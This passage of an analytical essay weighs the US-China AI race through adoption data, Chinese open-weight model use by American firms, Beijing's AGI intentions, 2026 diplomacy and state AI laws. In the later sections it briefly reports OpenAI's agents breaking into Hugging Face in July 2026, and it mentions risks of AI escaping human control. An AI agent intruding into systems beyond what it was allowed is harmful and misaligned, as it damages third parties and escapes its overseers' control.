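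The cases are good evidence that whoever invents a technology doesn't always gain the most from it, but they don't show that the widest user always does. Nor do they necessarily favour China. Ding has found that China scores much lower on measures of spreading technology through its economy than on measures of inventing it.

### What adoption surveys measure

In a 2024 survey of 1,600 business decision-makers for the software company SAS, 83% of Chinese respondents said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But 24% of American respondents said their organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of Chinese ones, so which country leads in the survey depends on the measure.

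The US Census Bureau found much lower adoption at about the same time. It asked a broad sample of American firms, most of them small, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, and about 5% said they had. In late 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the reported rate rose from about 10% to about 17%. The change in wording alone therefore made a difference nearly as large as many of the gaps commentators find between countries.

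Chinese adoption figures come mostly from company surveys and counts of individual users. An official Chinese internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. This figure counts individuals, including casual users, so it can't be compared with the share of firms using AI. Neither number shows whether AI changed how anyone works.

### AI+ and the factory floor

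In August 2025 China's State Council published its AI+ Initiative, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It sets a target penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for AI agents and "intelligent terminals", a category that includes phones and cars. According to JPMorganChase, AI is the new Five-Year Plan's main means of upgrading Chinese industry.

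The plan doesn't explain how to calculate penetration. If every new phone has an AI assistant, China could reach 70% without making its factories more productive. Officials who must meet a target also have reason to count generously. Building infrastructure is easier than getting people to use it. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, which it attributes to a shortage of advanced AI servers.

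The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. China's manufacturing output is about 1.6 times America's, so it installed roughly five times as many robots for each dollar of output. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements without frontier AI, but the figures show that Chinese factories automate quickly. Chinese companies can also use these factories to test AI that can control machines and to collect the data that Luong expects to give them an advantage.

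### Revenue and productivity

Leading-sector theorists measure advantage by revenue, and by that measure the United States is far ahead. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of China's best-known model developers, together took in about $75 million that year, a fiftieth as much, according to accounts they later disclosed to sell shares in Hong Kong. Sales have grown very fast in both countries since then. The comparison also leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, whose AI revenue is mixed in with the rest of their business. Alibaba aims for $100 billion in AI revenue within five years, according to a Bloomberg report that JPMorganChase cites.

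Revenue understates how widely Chinese models are used, because a company that publishes a model's weights earns nothing when someone else runs them. Low revenue can also reflect low prices rather than few users. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), calls the long-term viability of these business models uncertain.

Productivity would be the best measure of economic advantage, but neither country has shown much of a productivity gain from AI. Individual workers do become more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, found that an AI assistant helped more than 5,000 customer-support agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour. As of May 2026, JPMorganChase had found no such gain in the economy as a whole.

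The economist Daron Acemoglu offered one explanation of why large effects on some tasks can add up to little in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A country's productivity gain is roughly the share of its work that AI affects times the average saving on that work. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks, at an average saving of 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.7%

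Acemoglu's inputs date from much weaker models and are probably too low. But even if AI took on 40% of tasks at the same saving, the gain would be under 6% over the whole period. Gains of tens of percent a year would require AI to replace most human labour or greatly speed up invention, as Aschenbrenner expects. Acemoglu's estimate leaves out both possibilities. The evidence so far comes from a period in which AI mostly helped people do existing jobs, so it counts against large gains from today's use but doesn't show what effect AI systems working as scientists would have.

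### American customers for Chinese models

The strongest evidence that China is gaining economically from AI comes from the United States. The House committees' November 2026 report also looked at why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026) recounts in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the committees used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the AI model they choose. In August, 60% of American usage there, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

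This doesn't mean that Chinese models had 60% of American usage. If 60% went to open-weight models and most of those were Chinese, the Chinese share was somewhere between 30% and 60%. Other counts from the same service vary:

| Source | What it counts on OpenRouter | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, February to early July 2026 | Tokens used by enterprises | 30–46% |
| Bloomberg, summer 2026 | Tokens used by US companies | about 60% |
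| Washington Post, summer 2026 | All tokens | close to 60% |

The CNBC figures come from AI Central's *The Undercut*, the Bloomberg figures from eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, and the last row from Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. All of them show the Chinese share rising, from under 10% a year earlier by one estimate and 4.5% by another.

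OpenRouter is a small part of the market. AI Central reports that one Xiaomi model processed 4.21 trillion tokens a week there, 21.1% of the total. That implies about 20 trillion tokens a week for the whole service, or 86 trillion a month. Google said in October 2025 that its products and services were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 15 times as many. Google counts AI text in search results, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but even with a majority on OpenRouter, Chinese models could still account for a small share of all AI use.

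OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. People use a router to compare models and switch between them, so they probably care more about price than a bank with a Microsoft contract does. More than half of the traffic is programming. The data leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenRouter's data can also undercount the use of Chinese models, because it leaves out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. The House committees warn that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason. Nobody has a good count of such private use.

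Counting tokens also exaggerates the money at stake. If Chinese models handle 60% of the tokens, their share of spending depends on their price:

| Chinese price as a share of the American price | Chinese share of spending |
|---|---|
| 40% | 38% |
| 10% | 13% |
| One thirtieth | 5% |

The first two rows use the range that OpenRouter's staff gave CNBC, 60 to 90% cheaper. The last row uses the House committees' figure, that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Some published ratios are larger. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* puts DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, a ratio of 89, but this compares DeepSeek's cheap model with one of Anthropic's best. CAISI compared models of similar ability and found a far smaller difference, which means much of the price gap comes from buying a good-enough model instead of the best one.

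### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The committees looked closely at three companies, which told them they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees picked at least two of them because they were already known to use Chinese models, so the cases show why a company might switch but not how many have.

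Airbnb built a customer-service agent with Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The company told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". It also told CNBC that it mainly uses American models and that its limited use of Chinese ones goes only through American providers. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, said it treats all model output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

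Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, went furthest. It trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further to make its own product, Composer 2, which it advertised as comparable to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. It disclosed only later that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. Anysphere has now told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, makes the rival Grok models.

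Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks vague but shares their worry that Chinese models will win commercially because they are good enough and much cheaper. Meta, Nvidia and others publish American open-weight models, but he says these aren't as good as the Chinese ones. The committees want the government to help build better ones, with public computing power and lawful access to the outputs of American frontier models.

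### The frontier bet and the deployment bet

According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage that nobody can overcome, while China is betting on wide adoption at home, cheap models that are good enough, and exports that make other countries rely on Chinese technology.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, describes five races in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* by Chivvis and Kahl (2025). Four are to reach the frontier, to adopt AI across the economy, to adopt it in government and the armed forces, and to get other countries to use it. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which he would rather avoid. He thought the United States led at the frontier by about six months, but that the other races were much closer or China was ahead, especially in putting AI into physical machines.

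On the Brookings podcast, Chan (2026), who told Congress that AGI isn't Beijing's goal, compared China's approach to AI with its earlier adoption of computers and the internet, which it also valued most for what they could do for the rest of the economy. Edelman agreed that the power lies in diffusion, saying, "While we are looking for benchmarks, they are wiring the factory floor."

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. American companies also spread AI widely, because they dominate the cloud platforms and developer tools through which most businesses get it. JPMorganChase considers this a large American advantage that grows as customers build on those platforms. And some Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models closed because giving them away brings in too little money.

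Whether customers choose the better model or the cheaper one depends partly on the work. JPMorganChase thinks that in most applications a model 90% as capable and far cheaper will beat a frontier model. That is plausible when a customer asks one question and a person can correct a bad answer. It is less plausible for long jobs in which each step relies on the one before. If a cheap model gets 90% of steps right and an expensive one gets 99%, the cheap model will finish a 20-step job without an error 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) and the expensive one 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). As companies hand over longer jobs, a small lead in quality could become worth much more, which would favor America's bet on frontier models. But most customers may be happy to wait if Chinese models reach 99% a few months later.

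### Who gains when the other side is cheap

When an American company switches to a Chinese model, the United States as a whole may gain. A hypothetical American company pays an American laboratory $10 million a year, of which $4 million covers chips and power and $6 million is the laboratory's margin. The company switches to a Chinese open-weight model that does the job equally well on an American cloud. The cloud provider charges $3 million and has costs of $2.5 million, and the Chinese developer receives nothing. The company saves $7 million, the laboratory loses $6 million and the cloud provider makes $0.5 million, so Americans are $1.5 million better off overall.

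If the company bought the service directly from the Chinese developer at the same price and cost, Americans would still gain $1 million and the developer would make $0.5 million, so both countries would be richer. Most of the money in the example moves between Americans, which helps explain why American industry is split. More than 270 companies, led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against restricting open-weight models, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Most of them sell chips or cloud services, or buy AI. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive says the company has never sought a ban. The cheap models hurt American laboratories most, and Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, points out that they do so just as the laboratories prepare to sell shares to the public.

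The example leaves out what the laboratory would have done with its $6 million. If it would have spent the money on a better model, and if the first country to reach superintelligence takes everything, then losing that money could cost the United States far more than $1.5 million. Someone who accepts premise 2 will therefore see American companies' use of Chinese models as a defeat. On Ding's theory, it is more a benefit than a loss, because the models help American firms adopt AI faster. The House committees' alarm makes most sense if the leading-sector view is right, or if China can later exploit the dependence.

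### Where dependence gives leverage

The committees expect China to do that. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing power. It also reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committee compares this to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks, which Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove.

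But China cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, or raise the price of running it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer a published model, and that competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. China could withhold the next version. A company would then have a model that was falling behind, but it could move to another. Switching is quick for a company that sends simple requests through a router. The AI-assistant company Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. A company that had retrained a Chinese model on its own data, as Anysphere did, would have to retrain and test the replacement. The committees say this can take months.

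Closed models give their home government more direct control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department shut down access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide over hacking concerns, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. Washington meant to reduce a security risk, not to pressure customers, but every foreign company that relied on the model learned that an American official could cut off its access. Edelman had heard the same fear from Europeans at the Munich Security Conference, who worried about depending on both American and Chinese AI.

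Dependence on a supplier is hardest to escape when the product can't be copied. A customer can store a model's weights on a disk, but has to keep buying magnets, chips and robots, and a new supplier of those may need years to build a factory. China used its rare-earth controls to get the United States to shelve an export rule, and no restriction on Chinese models has yet won a comparable concession.

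## What the two governments and their companies say and do

China's hold on magnets and factories would worry Americans more if Beijing were also trying to build superintelligence first, as assumed in Premise 3. Test scores show how close Chinese models are to American ones but not what China's leaders want, so researchers have turned to plans, speeches and budgets. Since September 2026 they have also had a record of what the two governments can agree on.

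In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. This is good evidence that China's leaders want the world's strongest AI industry, as they wanted the strongest electric-car industry. But they could want that without believing that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner's argument requires evidence that they also want to reach superintelligence first.

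### Where the race story comes from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, looked for that evidence in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", now a chapter in a 2026 book. He accepts part of the race story, calling it plausible in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he rejects the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world, concluding in a line quoted by Rendall and colleagues that it "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

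In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with "When the Chips Are Down", which traces how technology companies used the race to argue for policies they wanted. An article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, is based on the study and draws on newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress and companies' submissions to the government. Such examples show that companies used the argument and what they asked for, but not how common the argument was or whether it was true.

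Other writers also trace the story to American industry and government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, found that the story's loudest proponents came from that industry and the US defence establishment. Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials in 2021 and 2022 first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and only later focused on China. By 2025 both American parties had adopted the story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

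The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees that the race is a fiction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The race between the superpowers could be real even though Americans talk about it more often than the Chinese do. Chinese officials have every reason not to announce it, so the question has to be settled with evidence from China.

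### What Beijing's plans contain

China's most comprehensive national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any one approach. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world but didn't let the first country to have them disarm the others.

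Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, make this case more fully in The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably not enough to reach it. The Communist Party's 2024 resolution on reform proposed a system for overseeing AI safety, and an April 2025 law promised private companies stronger rights. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI in China. They think the race to AGI is among American companies rather than between the two countries.

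Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Beijing does plan to link data centres into a national network, but to let many users share spare capacity. A network of mismatched chips at distant sites is poorly suited to training one enormous model.

The absence of centralised compute is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence. It is a good reason to think that the Chinese state isn't running a crash programme, but Alibaba or DeepSeek could still be racing towards AGI. Washington hasn't pooled America's AI chips either, and the American push for AGI comes from private companies with official encouragement.

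### A word with two meanings

Some of the dispute comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that rivals a human's. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A month later Beijing's city government published measures to promote it, which covered computing power, data, large language models and uses in fields such as medicine and finance. An American reader could still take the Politburo's call as the start of a race to AGI.

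The ambiguity also weakens the sceptics' case. Chinese founders use the same phrase for what Sam Altman of OpenAI calls AGI, so the line in the Five-Year Plan could have either meaning.

Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots and factory data is partly an investment in AGI, and spreading AI through the economy is harder to distinguish from racing to AGI than most American accounts suggest.

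### Signs of a larger ambition

The heads of several leading Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has said it is DeepSeek's goal, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has similar hopes. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's primary objective in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. That September he called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October NBC report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

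These founders have less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. State banks can help, and in January 2025 the Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain, including those building robots and chip factories as well as models. That is about $28 billion a year, or 4% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

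China also shows signs of secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A government that considered AGI decisive would take such precautions, but so would one that feared its best engineers would be hired by foreign companies or arrested abroad, as Huawei's finance chief was in Canada at America's request in 2018.

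Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories still publish the weights of many of their best models, which is odd if they expect whoever reaches superintelligence first to take everything. But a laboratory that is behind gives away less by publishing than the leader would, so it might stop once it got ahead.

Nearly all the evidence of Chinese restraint dates from after October 2022, when the chip controls began, which is a harder problem for the sceptics. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. She says this to explain China's different strategy, but an advocate of export controls could cite it as proof that the controls work, because it implies that Chinese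 laboratories might behave more like American ones if they had as many chips.

### What public documents can hide

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing holds few open hearings on AI policy, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. Governments also keep their most important weapons programmes out of public documents. China's leaders, for example, did not announce their January 1955 decision to build an atomic bomb.

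Some kinds of silence are more informative than others. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that China has a secret state programme to build superintelligence. Such a programme would probably stay out of published plans. If there is a 90% chance that the plans would omit it, then finding no mention of it lowers the analyst's estimate only slightly:

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

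The programme would also need a great many chips. The state would have to take them from companies that are already short of them, and put them in buildings that satellites can see. If there is only a 30% chance that outsiders would miss all this, finding no sign of it lowers the estimate much further:

0.3 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11%

The percentages are invented, but the comparison shows why the chips matter more than the wording of the AI+ Initiative. It also shows why nobody should be certain, because a programme that was still small, or hidden inside a company's ordinary work, would leave few traces. Beijing's current intentions are also a poor guide to the 2030s, because it could change them within months, whereas building chip factories takes years.

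The evidence supports the claims that China wants to lead the world in AI and that several of its companies want to build AGI, but not the claim that the Chinese state is now racing to superintelligence. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that experts in both countries had publicly expressed concern about AI escaping human control. China's leaders have therefore heard from experts in their own country that superintelligence might be dangerous as well as valuable.

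### Who used China to argue for what

American companies have used the same rival to argue for very different policies. Most of these examples come from Transformer:

| Company | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training |
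| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chips |

Several companies also cited the rivalry with China to argue against AI laws. In each case, the policy the company wanted would have helped its business, even though Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the rivalry.

The arms and software companies did well while they were making the argument about China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, so the China argument may not have won them the contracts.

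Some of the claims were specific enough to check. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. An official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He may have meant only government money. The United States spends far more when private investment is included.

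In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and is now a senior State Department official. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely (2024) argued that the commission had little evidence of a comparable Chinese effort, and compared its report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and air force officers insisted that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful.

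Rendall and colleagues see the technology industry as another group that has privileged information, gains from competition and exaggerates a foreign threat. The companies may still be right, but their motives are a reason to ask for evidence from other sources. Measurements by government testers and Epoch AI support the claim that Chinese models are close. The companies have offered very little evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence.

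The sceptics have interests too. Transformer's main funder also funds work on AI risk, and people who want a treaty have reason to hope that China isn't racing. Graylin, who built American companies' businesses in China and criticises the race narrative, accepts that Washington's strategic concerns are genuine.

Wang's views seem to have changed. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than they are.

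### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to want their country to lead in AI, but not by dropping safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The institute favours regulation, and its question described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which must have raised support for that option.

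There is no comparable Chinese survey about racing. The closest evidence is a 2024 Ipsos poll of many countries, in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of American ones said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese respondents were mostly educated, connected city-dwellers, and enthusiasm for AI products is weak evidence of a wish to beat America. The polls don't show much public demand in either country for a race whatever the consequences.

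### From Washington to Shenzhen

In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but America set the global standard. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge.

They agreed to hold them in September, when Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit. Both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, to meet by November. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would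 require a message, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Less than a week after the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to cover evaluating advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents directly. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he didn't say whether the incident channel was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

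On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department filed its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Bessent's Treasury, which was negotiating with China about AI safety, had helped write the rule.

At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Global Times. At the regional summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The two statements are compatible if Trump accepts an understanding between two governments but not a global body with power over American companies. Back in Washington, he spoke of "joint guardrails" but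 added, "But whoever wins SI wins."

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should never take major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he insisted the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which America had to stay ahead. He also said that China was ordering few H200s and was probably many years behind in chips.

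VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The Global Times's report of what Xi said about human control doesn't mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Bessent's version of the new agreement covers far more, but no text defines what counts as a "major" action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports the principle, but told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

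Xi also planned to attend the G20 summit in Florida in December. As of the Shenzhen meeting, public records showed an agenda and a promised channel, but no evidence that anyone had used the channel.

### Strength, provocation or neither

Aschenbrenner's plan was for the United States to get decisively ahead and then offer China a deal. A supporter of this plan could point out that Xi agreed to a dialogue after four years of chip controls, and met Trump three days after a new control. The controls have at least not made talks impossible.

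But Chinese officials had said they wanted to cooperate on AI safety well before 2026. In Paris in February 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and policy experts launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, with government support and a proposal for international cooperation. That July, Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for governing AI worldwide. China gave up little by making these offers, and they may have been partly for show. Still, they make it hard to credit American pressure for China's willingness to negotiate. Washington seems to have changed its position more in 2026 than Beijing did. The deal is also much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner had in mind, and America's lead of six to eight months is not the decisive lead he thought his deal would require.

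Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the opposite argument, that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This would be a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Some Chinese behaviour fits this argument, especially the push to replace American chips and the advice not to travel. But after nine years of American warnings and four of export controls, there is no public sign that Beijing has started a crash programme for superintelligence, and Xi is still asking for coordination. That doesn't mean it is safe to keep talking of a race.

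If China does start such a programme, each camp will claim that it was right, but the timing would help to decide between them. A start soon after a severe new American restriction would suggest that the restriction provoked the programme, while a start when Chinese chips became plentiful would suggest that Beijing had been waiting until it had enough of them.

The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it believed in a decisive race either. Rendall and colleagues cite its repeated loosening of the chip controls as evidence. A government convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would rule the world would be very unlikely to license H200 sales to its only serious rival.

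The diplomacy of 2026 gives little support to either theory. It shows that the two governments can discuss accidents and human control while they compete over chips. That is useful, but restraint would require each government to be sure that the other is holding back, and the incident channel can't provide that assurance. A warning through the channel would come only after something had gone wrong, and only if the side responsible chose to send it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the public learned of it from Hugging Face before OpenAI had worked out that its own systems were responsible. Another such incident would test whether Washington learns of an American failure in time to tell Beijing, and whether it is willing to do so.

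## Whether regulation loses the race

Lawmakers write AI safety rules partly to prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or at least to make companies report them quickly. Many people who see AI as a race object that such rules would give China the lead.

The objection that regulation would slow American companies down has some force. The best American models are only six to eight months ahead of China's. A law that made every American laboratory spend three months on tests and paperwork before each release would use up close to half of that lead. Engineers would have less time to improve models if they had to write reports for regulators. Each of the fifty states could also pass a different law, and companies would have to follow the strictest or leave some states. Europe passed the first comprehensive AI law and has no company at the frontier. *The AI Race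 Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, identifies three claims on which this argument depends: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and coming first adds more to national security than the rules would. Abiri rejects all three. The second is the easiest to check, because the dates of laws can be compared with the delays companies announce.

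### The argument in use

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated reason was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, so it is unclear how much the China argument contributed. He then convened a group of experts, whose report led to a new law in 2025, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

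The next campaign was for a national ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to impose for ten years. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted with the majority. Despite the warnings about China, senators would not cancel state protections when Congress had nothing to put in their place.

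The Trump administration then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the department and xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

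Congress has been moving the other way. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and in July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both houses in November, and the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. The speed of AI has also become an argument for state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

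### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times as many as the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model needed. The laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires these large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, acting on its own or escaping control. A developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, and the "system cards" that laboratories already publish can count as this summary. Developers have 15 days to report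 a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

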